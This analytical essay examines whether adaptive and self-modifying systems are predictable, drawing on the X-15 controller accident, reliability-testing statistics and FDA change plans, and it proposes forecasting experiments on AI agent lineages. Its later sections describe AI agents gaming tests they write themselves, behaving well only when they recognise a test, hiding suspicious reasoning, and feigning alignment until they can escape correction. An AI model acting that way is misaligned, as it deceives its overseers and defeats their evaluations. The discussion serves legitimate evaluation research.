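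An adaptive controller changes K during flight. The X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, was a severe test of this idea because it left the dense atmosphere and came back within minutes. One of the three X-15s had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised each gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, a sign that the aircraft was close to instability. It then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. The designers therefore didn't need to know the aircraft's aerodynamics accurately.

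The editor here was a fixed rule, and it could change only the gains for pitch, roll and yaw.

### Sixty-four flights and an accident

The MH-96 controller first flew in December 1961 and made 65 flights. Only two lasting faults affected its performance, and the pilots noticed just one of them. The controller also kept the aircraft's handling the same when engineers coated one side of the tail with about half an inch of experimental material. In a simulator, it kept the aircraft flyable even after researchers had altered the aerodynamics so much that nobody could have flown the aircraft unaided.

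Pilots found the MH-96 much better than the fixed-gain controllers on the other two aircraft during flight above the atmosphere and during re-entry. In denser air, they rated the two systems about the same.

However, the gains often strayed from the values the designers intended. Looseness in the mechanical controls could hide the small oscillations that the MH-96 relied on, so during re-entry a gain could stay at its maximum while the control surfaces became more powerful. Large pilot commands could also saturate the electronics and mask the oscillations, and the MH-96 would then raise the gain when it should have lowered it. NASA describes two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and pitch commands were using all their available movement.

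Major Michael Adams piloted the last flight, on 15 November 1967. About a minute after launch, electrical arcing in the motor of an experimental probe disturbed the aircraft's electrical systems. The probe had flown without trouble at lower altitudes, and NASA (2015) reports that engineers had assumed it would be safe at any altitude.

According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, the aircraft drifted off its heading as it climbed and was 15 degrees off at its peak of 266,000 feet. It kept turning and entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. The ground controllers couldn't see its heading and told Adams he was in good shape. He came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, upside down and diving, but still had a good chance of recovery.

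The MH-96 then began to oscillate, moving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at their maximum speed. This prevented it from lowering the pitch gain as the air grew denser. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later, according to the timeline in Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, and Adams died.

### What the investigators blamed

The official accident board concluded that the MH-96 adaptive controller had caused the break-up. It attributed the earlier loss of heading to distraction, a misread instrument and possible vertigo. Neither of its two main recommendations, to give the control room a heading display and to screen pilots for vertigo, concerned the controller.

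Barshi and colleagues put more weight on the organisation's failures. Management hadn't required tests of the probe in the conditions it would meet, and ground control didn't abandon the mission despite clear signs of malfunction. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had done so. They found no evidence that disorientation impaired Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres, and point out that his main instrument had two display modes that he could have confused. Adams also seems to have forgotten to switch off the MH-96 when he took manual control of the small steering rockets. Switching it off would probably have prevented the final oscillation.

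These accounts agree that the controller's oscillation broke the aircraft apart, but they differ about why it was diving. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky offer another explanation. They simulated the flight with an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface, which they assumed the electrical fault could have caused. The simulated aircraft drifted, spun and developed an oscillation in its gains, but the simulation didn't reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin.

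They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, which recovered and completed the manoeuvre, and concluded that modern controllers would have made every X-15 flight safe. The simulation is too weak to support such a broad claim. They assumed the 80% loss of effectiveness and had designed the new controller specifically to handle such a loss. In the timeline by Barshi and colleagues, the electrical disturbance also ended 44 seconds before the final oscillation began.

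### What the earlier flights could predict

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only accident up to that time in which an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control lost its crew. That is a good record, but the X-15's own flights were too few to establish that the system was safe. If every flight had carried the same independent risk, 64 flights without a loss would have ruled out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 4.6% per flight. The flights also weren't identical, and the fatal one combined an electrical fault, a spin and a steep dive.

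Describing function analysis, a mathematical technique engineers already had, could have given a better warning. It approximates how a component with limits, such as an actuator that can move only so fast, responds to oscillations of different sizes. An oscillation can sustain itself if the signal goes around the control loop and returns with the same size and timing. NASA reports that the review published in 2014 used this technique to understand the final oscillation. Jeb Orr, one of the reviewers, said that designers who relied on simulation alone might not have found it.

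So at least part of the behaviour was predictable from the design, though nobody could have foreseen the whole chain of events. The controller's tendency to oscillate at high gain was also known before the flight. The analysis was feasible because engineers had a short, fixed description of how the controller changed itself, which they would not have for an agent that rewrites its own code.

### Stability proofs with a false premise

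After the X-15, theorists looked for adaptive controllers they could prove stable, and by the end of the 1970s they had several such proofs. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that these controllers could still become unstable in practice.

The proofs assumed that designers knew the relative degree of the system they were controlling, which is roughly the number of stages of lag between a command and its effect. But real systems also have very fast dynamics that models leave out, such as the bending of an aircraft's structure and the lag in its actuators. These dynamics usually have little effect, but an adaptive controller can raise its gain enough to make them significant.

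In the simplest case, the controller multiplies a signal w by an adjustable gain k, and changes k at a rate that depends on the error e:

dk/dt = w × e

Suppose that both the signal and the error contain a wave of the same frequency, so that w = b + c sin ωt and e = a sin ωt. Then

w × e = ab sin ωt + ac sin² ωt

The first term averages zero over a full cycle. The second averages ac/2 and is never negative when a and c are positive, so k keeps rising. With a = 0.1 and c = 1, k rises by an average of 0.05 per second, or 3 per minute.

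If the model were exact, adaptation would eventually remove the error and k would stop rising. But if the model omits some dynamics, there may be no value of k that removes the error, and k can climb until it excites those dynamics and makes the system unstable. Rohrs and colleagues identified two possible triggers, a command that varies at certain frequencies and a persistent disturbance of any frequency, such as the hum from a 60 Hz power supply. Even a constant disturbance can have this effect.

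Rohrs and colleagues proved that parts of the adaptation mechanism have infinite gain, meaning that the ratio of output size to input size has no upper limit. They described their argument that this leads to instability as somewhat heuristic, and supported it with simulations. They concluded that engineers couldn't use the published algorithms with confidence on systems with unmodelled dynamics.

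The stability theorems were correct, but they relied on a premise that physical systems don't satisfy. Proofs about idealised self-modifying agents could fail to apply to real systems for the same reason. In adaptive control, even a small error in the premises can have a large effect, because the adaptation itself can push the system into the region where the model is wrong.

### How engineers limited the drift

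One remedy is to stop adapting when the error is small enough to be noise. Another is to add a "leak" that constantly pulls the gain back towards zero:

dk/dt = w × e − σk

In the example above, the average push was 0.05 per second. If σ is 0.01 and the push stays the same, k will settle near 5, where the leak cancels the push. But the leak also pulls on gains that were already correct.

A third remedy, called projection, keeps the gains within a range the designers choose. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use it in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* to establish robustness to unmodelled dynamics without restricting the system's starting conditions. Their result applies to linear systems that don't change over time and whose internal states engineers can measure, so it replaces the old assumptions with new ones that still need checking.

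Rohrs and colleagues discuss a different approach, in which the system receives commands varied enough to reveal the correct gains. This can make the system stable enough to tolerate some modelling error, but they warn that the amount may be extremely small. A timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) places these robustness modifications well before the first guaranteed robustness margins, so the problem took a long time to bring under control.

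NASA later tested controllers that used neural networks to correct an aircraft's response. In one series of flights, engineers deliberately made the aircraft less stable to imitate a failure, and adaptation restored some of the lost stability. But the network kept changing as the pilot continued to manoeuvre. Results in another series were mixed. At one point, the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforced each other, producing an oscillation.

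NASA could fly adaptive control software without a complete proof of safety because it tested the software under restricted conditions and kept a conventional controller available to take over. Switching to the conventional controller works only if the problem is noticed in time and that controller can still fly the aircraft. In the X-15 accident, only 17 seconds passed between the start of the final oscillation and the aircraft's break-up.

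The adaptive controller for NASA's Space Launch System rocket makes smaller changes. It supplements a fixed-gain controller, strengthening the response when the rocket is far off course and weakening it when unwanted oscillations appear. NASA chose a simple algorithm that engineers could analyse with conventional measures of stability. In 2013 it tested the software on an F/A-18 jet that imitated the rocket's motion over more than 100 trajectories, including extreme ones.

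Limits on adaptation don't guarantee safety by themselves. The MH-96 had a maximum gain, but it suited thin air and was far too high in dense air. Even if every fixed gain within the limits is stable, changing the gain rapidly can cause instability.

### Medical software that changes after approval

Medical regulators have mostly avoided this problem by approving software that doesn't change by itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls an algorithm locked if it gives the same result every time it gets the same input. An adaptive algorithm may give a different result after learning from new data. In 2019 the FDA noted that the AI-based devices it had authorised typically used locked algorithms.

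Locking makes the approved version easier to test, but it also delays improvements, because a significant change may require a new application. The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve such plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. A plan has three parts:

1. A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
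2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results each change must achieve.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each one, as long as it follows the protocol. For example, a company might plan to retrain software that detects bleeding in brain scans so that it works with a new type of scanner. The plan could require the new version to find at least 90% of bleeds in a set of scans kept aside for testing. If it found fewer, the company couldn't release it under the plan.

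This turns a vague expectation that updates will be safe into a testable forecast. But the test must be large enough. If the reserved set contains 200 scans with bleeding, a version whose true detection rate is only 88% will still pass more than a fifth of the time. Also, if each version may be two percentage points worse than the one before, five updates could lower performance by ten points without any breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the one that the FDA originally authorised would prevent this.

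An authorised plan is evidence only that reviewers accepted the proposed tests. Patients and equipment in hospitals may differ from those in the reserved set, so somebody would have to measure each version's performance after release to find out whether the updated devices worked well there.

Some medical devices adapt without a review of every change. For example, certain automated insulin pumps recalculate a patient's background insulin rate from recent use. Like the MH-96, they follow a rule that people wrote and adjust a few numbers within limits. This is very different from letting a diagnostic model retrain itself on whatever data it receives and immediately use the result on patients.

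### From a few gains to a whole program

One reason to be cautious about applying these records to AI agents is that agents can be modified in far more ways. If engineers divide each of the MH-96's three gains into 100 values, a computer can check all one million combinations for a given flight condition. Nobody could check every possible version of even a short text file, and a small edit to an agent's code may change its behaviour completely.

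A controller's task is also easier to specify than a coding agent's. Engineers can measure the gap between the intended and actual motion many times a second, whereas a coding agent may leave a security hole that nobody notices for months. Medical software falls in between, because doctors can eventually establish whether a scan showed bleeding, though often not immediately.

The failures are informative even though the systems were simple. The MH-96 changed only three gains, and it failed in a combination of conditions that 64 earlier flights hadn't tested. Conditions that cause failure would usually be harder to find in a system with more freedom to modify itself.

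The successes suggest that adaptation can be useful and fairly predictable when people fix the rule for making changes, limit what it can alter, and know the conditions in which those limits are safe. None of the controllers or devices described here could rewrite its own rule for adapting, so their records offer almost no direct evidence about recursive self-improvement.

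## How a test of predictability could be designed

The X-15's adaptive controller flew 64 times before the accident, but nobody had written down beforehand how likely it was to fail. Its record therefore can't show how well engineers could have predicted its behaviour, and most of the evidence on AI agents has the same limitation. To test predictability, researchers would have to record forecasts beforehand that could turn out to be wrong, then run enough trials to tell skill from luck.

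### What to decide before the run

Researchers would first choose the property to forecast and the kinds of modification the agent may make. For the refund agent, the property might be that it grants at most 5% of the requests that company policy forbids. The agent might be allowed to edit its instructions, memory and code, but not the weights of its language model. Both choices limit what the result can show. For example, good forecasts of this agent would be little help in predicting an agent that retrains itself.

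Agents tend to adapt to any test whose results reach them. Pu and colleagues therefore recommend separate tests for the editor to learn from, for deciding which modifications the agent adopts, and for researchers to use only in reporting. They would run the reporting tests on a disposable copy of each version and withhold the results from the agent for the whole run. They cite an experiment in which agents wrote their own tests and could keep passing them while doing worse on sealed ones. Researchers should also fix the pass mark in advance, or they may be tempted to choose one that the agent happens to meet.

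The forecasters then register their probabilities with someone outside the project. The test should compare each forecast with two simple baselines. One is the prediction that an agent that passes now will keep passing. The other is the base rate, the share of similar lineages that failed in a pilot run. A forecaster who can't beat both has shown no insight into the particular agent. Forecasting experiments so far haven't always reported these comparisons.

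One lineage can't show whether a failure was likely or a fluke, so researchers would run many from the same starting agent. Before the run, these lineages are identical, so a forecaster has no reason to give them different probabilities, and the best possible forecast for each is the true failure rate of the group. Researchers therefore have to ask for a second forecast after a few generations, when the lineages have begun to differ, to find out whether anyone can tell which ones will fail.

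Researchers also have to include in their results the lineages that break down or run out of money, since the survivors alone would make the systems look safer than they are. Some copies of the starting agent should take the same tests without modifying themselves. If these copies' scores vary by three points from one test to the next, a three-point fall in a modified agent's score may have nothing to do with its modifications.

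Programs that had passed every test often failed once experimenters added a rule about delegated permissions, so researchers should hide some changes in conditions from both agents and forecasters. Hidden tests that search for the agent's worst behaviour can reveal that a failure exists, but researchers need a representative sample of requests to estimate how often customers would encounter it.

Researchers can't write a test for a side effect they haven't thought of, but Quintin Pope describes a way to look for such effects. Researchers collect many outputs from a model before and after training, sort them into groups by content, and have another model label each group. If 90% of the texts in a group about the merits of geese come from the model after training, training has probably made it more favourable to geese. Forecasters could predict the number of surprising groups, even if they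 couldn't predict their contents.

To test whether a changeable editor makes forecasting harder, researchers could copy one version of the agent, then have the original editor continue modifying some copies and the rewritten editor modify the others, on the same tasks and with the same budget. Such comparisons are rare. Pu and colleagues cite a review of 114 studies, 26 of which used the term "recursive self-improvement" and claimed to improve an improvement procedure. Only four of those 26 compared earlier and later procedures from identical starting points with equal budgets.

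### Counting lineages

Suppose that every lineage has the same probability p of losing the property within 20 generations, independently of the others. The probability that none of n lineages fails is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If none does fail, the highest value of p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 300 lineages, p is 0.0099, or about 1%. If none of them fails, the risk is probably below 1% for this agent over 20 generations under the test conditions.

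This calculation has to use the number of lineages, not generations, because versions in the same lineage share most of their code and memory and so aren't independent. Fifteen lineages of 20 generations also produce 300 tested versions, but if none of the 15 fails, the upper limit on the risk per lineage is about 18%. Failures within a lineage aren't independent either. A lineage that picks up a fault in generation 3 and keeps it will fail 18 of its 20 tests, but researchers should count this as one persistent failure.

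Pu and colleagues propose that a lineage should pass only if every required property holds at every scheduled test. A lineage that leaks customers' data in generation 7 and stops in generation 8 would fail, even if its first and last versions leak nothing. Researchers would then report the share of lineages that passed.

Small risks add up over a long lineage. If each generation carries a 0.1% risk of failure, the risk over 1,000 generations is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Butler and Finelli (1993) apply the same arithmetic to software that handles a long series of inputs in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. To keep the total below 1%, the risk per generation would have to stay below about 0.001%. Researchers could show directly that the total is below 1% by running 300 lineages of 1,000 generations each with no failures. At Composer's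 pace of one version every five hours, each lineage would take about seven months, though they could all run at once.

### Failures too rare to test for

Testing at this scale is expensive but possible, except when the failures being tested for must almost never happen. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, consider flight software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that failure rate, a single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running together, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

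These figures assume that the failure rate stays constant. Butler and Finelli note that if the rate changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately at each time of interest, which takes even more testing. A self-modifying agent's failure rate may well change.

Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating from a program's failure rate, which fell as engineers repaired its faults. The probability of failure per input dropped from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

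Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approach the problem from the side of belief. Suppose someone knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. They calculate that this person should give it a probability of

t₀/(t₀ + t)

of running for a further time t without failing. After 1,000 perfect hours, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, but only a 10% chance of surviving another 9,000. Someone who already has good reason to trust the program can be more confident, but that confidence comes mainly from the earlier reasons and not from the test.

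Repairs weaken even this evidence. A bad repair can make software worse by any amount, so a perfect record from before the repair is useful only if we are confident that the repair introduced no new fault. Littlewood and Strigini think the only way to gain this confidence is to run the repaired program for a long time. An agent that modifies itself every five hours does not run unchanged for long enough to be tested this way.

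Adding more safeguards doesn't necessarily help, because they may fail together. Butler and Finelli give the example of separately written versions of a program, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they instead fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably not include a single joint failure. Two monitors that run on the same language model could easily miss the same problems.

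*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Littlewood and Strigini's more practical suggestion is to arrange matters so that nobody needs the software to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines at the time didn't let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed other protection as well. For the refund agent, this protection could be the fixed payment program that blocks anything above 50 dollars. The risk of a larger payment is then at most

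P(agent gets around the program) + P(program has a fault)

This calculation is cautious because it assumes that every agent that gets around the program will misuse its freedom. It also gives researchers a narrower question to test, since they can attack one short program thousands of times but can't list everything a self-modifying agent might do.

### Finite evidence and endless possibilities

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues that no amount of testing can establish how a language model will behave. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), he compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth. The other is to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. Both rules fit everything that anyone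 could have observed before that date, so no earlier test could have told them apart. (The date has passed, but anyone can substitute a later one.)

People can put a model in an endless variety of situations, and researchers observe only a tiny share of them. Arvan infers that infinitely many misaligned rules will always fit the evidence. He concludes that safety tests can at best give an illusion of success, and that people can't know that a model has learned the wrong rule until it misbehaves.

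His premise is correct, but it applies to everything we know from experience. *do infinite alternatives make ai alignment impossible*, a post on LessWrong, points out that all observations of gravity so far also fit the theory that gravity will stop working next year, or the year after. People reject these theories because a simpler one explains the same facts. But the post argues that simplicity is probably a worse guide to language models, since training can have complicated, unintended effects. This seems reasonable, given that training on insecure code made models misbehave in conversations unrelated to code.

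The number of bad rules doesn't determine how probable they are, though. Suppose someone believes that the probability of an agent turning against its designers at generation k is

0.01/(k(k + 1))

The probabilities for the infinitely many values of k add up to only 0.01. Someone can therefore believe both that infinitely many bad rules fit the evidence and that the agent has a 99% chance of never turning. Records of many similar agents would help to check whether 0.01 is the right figure.

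Arvan's own remedy also depends on induction. He thinks people can get adequate behaviour from AI only in the ways they get it from one another, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. These practices work only if someone can predict from limited experience how people, or models, will respond to them.

His example is more convincing without the date. A model has no obvious reason to start lying on a particular day, but one with its own goals might have a reason to behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Arvan observes that no safety test has shown how a model behaves when it really has power over humanity. Researchers can move an agent's clock forward or give it false evidence that nobody is watching, but these methods work only if the agent is fooled.

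### Agents that recognise a test

Suppose that an agent behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and recognises a share r of all tests. Researchers will then measure

measured failure rate = real failure rate × (1 − r)

If the agent grants forbidden refunds in 20% of real conversations and recognises 99% of tests, they will measure a rate of 0.2% and probably approve it. If it recognises only 5% of tests, they will measure 19%. A forecaster who learned from tests the agent nearly always recognised would greatly underestimate the rate in real use, and more tests of the same kind would only make the forecaster more confident.

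The replay experiment at OpenAI suggests that this objection is serious for artificial tests, which GPT-5.2 nearly always recognised, but much weaker for tests made from ordinary use, which it rarely recognised. Williams and colleagues only asked the model to classify conversations, so their results don't show whether it acts differently when it suspects a test, or whether it would always report its suspicions.

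A good experiment would directly measure whether the agent recognises tests. Researchers could mix replayed conversations with new ones and ask a separate copy of each version to tell them apart. They would have to repeat this as the lineage develops, because later versions may be better at telling the difference. They could also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. A growing gap would be a warning even if the agent's answers about tests stayed the same.

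Using these results to train the agent would be a mistake. Pu and colleagues cite work in which penalising suspicious reasoning could remove the visible signs without stopping the unwanted actions. An editor rewarded for closing the gap between tests and real use might likewise produce an agent that hides the gap better.

Replaying old conversations can't test how an agent behaves in situations that have never occurred. No company has a record of customers dealing with an agent that was able to prevent its own shutdown, and an agent may recognise a simulation of such a situation as a test more easily than it would a replayed refund request.

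### The first attempt that matters

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that the most important case can't be tested in advance. They give part of their argument in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* and *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, which accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that today's AI systems don't understand their own weights well enough to redesign themselves as they please, but that later systems eventually will. A system that reflects on its goals will use its present preferences to decide which goals to keep. If those preferences differ from people's, the goals it keeps will too, however well it understands what its makers wanted.

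Yudkowsky and Soares give curiosity as an example. Suppose training has given a system an impulse to explore. Once the system can calculate the value of new information, it may regard the impulse as a crude substitute for that calculation and remove it. In the same way, a system could undo people's early progress in giving it humane goals "in an afternoon". They also expect small differences at the start of this process to lead to very different goals at the end.

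People usually learn to build reliable machines by watching earlier ones fail. Yudkowsky and Soares think this won't work with a superintelligence, because a failure could leave nobody able to correct the next one. Any system that people had tested and corrected would be one they could still correct, so the first system that could escape correction would be in a situation no test had covered. Some part of its design would have to work the first time.

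Part of this argument can be tested now. Researchers could start 300 lineages from identical agents and another 300 from agents whose memories each differ by one sentence. If small differences matter as much as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, the second group should become much more varied than the first. But present agents don't reflect on their goals in the way the argument requires, so a negative result would count only slightly against it.

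Researchers can also test forecasts across rising capability. They would study weaker models, forecast how a stronger one will change itself, run it, and then move up to the next. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula that suggests how much a run of successes is worth. If a method has succeeded in all of n independent trials, and one knows nothing else about it, the probability that it will succeed in the next is

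(n + 1)/(n + 2)

After four successful steps and no failures, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 5/6, or about 83%, that the next step will succeed. It takes 18 successes in a row to reach 95%. Even these estimates are optimistic, because the rule assumes that the next step resembles the earlier ones, and it might not if the system can escape correction.

A company could instead keep the agent within the range it has tested, by allowing only familiar kinds of modification and giving the agent no new access. Engineers often build trust by changing a proven design a little at a time. Littlewood and Strigini warn that this works less well for software, since nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. A one-line edit may take an agent far outside the tested range. Limiting access is easier, because engineers can list the accounts, tools and networks that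 the agent may use. But the agent could still become better at using the access it has, and the company would give up whatever it might have gained from new powers.

These replies narrow the gap between earlier tests and the first critical attempt, but don't close it. Forecasts could be right at every step until a system becomes able to escape correction, and then be wrong. The argument shows that evidence about this step would be missing, but not that the system would fail. Yudkowsky and Soares support that further claim mainly with analogies to evolution and human psychology.

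### One complete experiment

Researchers could run a full trial with the refund agent. They would build it on three language models of increasing capability and pair each model with two kinds of editor, one fixed and one that the agent can rewrite, which makes six groups. With 300 lineages in each group and 20 generations in each lineage, the experiment would produce 36,000 versions of the agent.

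Every version would face 400 hidden requests that company policy forbids, and 100 valid ones to check that it doesn't refuse everyone. It would fail if it granted more than 20 (5%) of the forbidden requests or fewer than 80 of the valid ones. Testing every version would take 18 million conversations, or $180,000 at one cent each. The modifications would cost extra.

Running this many tests can produce false alarms. An agent that really grants 3% of forbidden requests has about a 1% chance of granting more than 5% in a test of 400 requests. If the tests are independent, it has almost a one-in-five chance of exceeding 5% at least once in 20 generations. Researchers would therefore repeat any failed test with 2,000 new requests of the same kind, and count a failure only if the agent fails again. An agent with a true rate of 3% would almost never exceed 5% on the larger test.

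Each group would go through the same stages:

1. Before the run, forecasters state what share of the lineages will fail by generation 20.
2. After generation 5, they read the code, memory and visible test results of every lineage that is still passing. They then give the probability that it will fail in generation 6, and the probability that it will fail by generation 20.
3. After generation 10, the company changes its refund policy in a random half of the lineages. It tells the agents about the new policy, but the forecasters haven't seen it.
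4. After generation 20, researchers score the forecasts and compare them with both simple rivals.

The forecasters would work through the models from weakest to strongest, seeing the full results for each before forecasting the next. All payments would pass through the program with the 50-dollar limit, which engineers would have already proved correct.

Suppose that all 300 lineages in one group are still passing at generation 5, and that 20% of them go on to fail. Someone who predicts that nothing will change gives each lineage a failure probability of 0 and has a Brier score of 0.20. Someone who gives the base rate of 0.2 for each has a score of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. Now suppose that a forecaster can divide the lineages into two equal halves, with failure rates of 5% and 35%, and gives those probabilities. The expected score is

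½(0.05 × 0.95) + ½(0.35 × 0.65) = 0.1375

The advantage over the base rate is 0.0225. With 300 lineages, this is about 3.5 times its standard error, so luck would be an unlikely explanation. With 30 lineages, it would be only about 1.1 times its standard error, and luck could plausibly explain it.

The possible results bear on the four answers as follows.

| Result | Answer it would favour |
|---|---|
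| No forecaster beats the simple rivals in any group, even one generation ahead and with full access to the code | Prediction is impossible |
| The 50-dollar limit holds in every lineage, while many lineages lose the property that researchers only tested | Proof can guarantee what observation can't |
| Forecasts beat the rivals for some editors and horizons but not others, and a second run shows the same pattern | Predictability varies, and people have to find out case by case |
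| Forecasts do well on familiar models and rules, but lose their advantage after the policy change or on the next model | Observation is necessary but not sufficient |

None of these results would settle whether self-modifying AI systems are predictable in general. If every forecaster failed, a better one might still succeed, and the theorems about undecidable programs would be no more relevant than before. But good forecasts from a single group would refute the claim that nobody can predict anything useful about a self-modifying agent.

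The second result would support using proof only for limits that engineers can state precisely. If the agent found another way to pay customers, the proof about the payment program would still be correct, but one of the premises needed to apply it would be false. Engineers would then have a reason to test such premises more aggressively.

The third and fourth results could easily occur together. Forecasts might work for fixed editors but fail for changeable ones, and also become less accurate with each stronger model. The size of that decline in accuracy would then matter more than the choice between the two answers, because a company could use it to decide how far ahead to rely on a forecast.

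If the forecasts kept their advantage through the policy change and on both of the stronger models, that would be evidence against the fourth answer for agents of about this strength. But the evidence would come only from agents that the researchers could have stopped at any time. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, success on the two stronger models would justify only 75% confidence that the forecasts would work on the next one.
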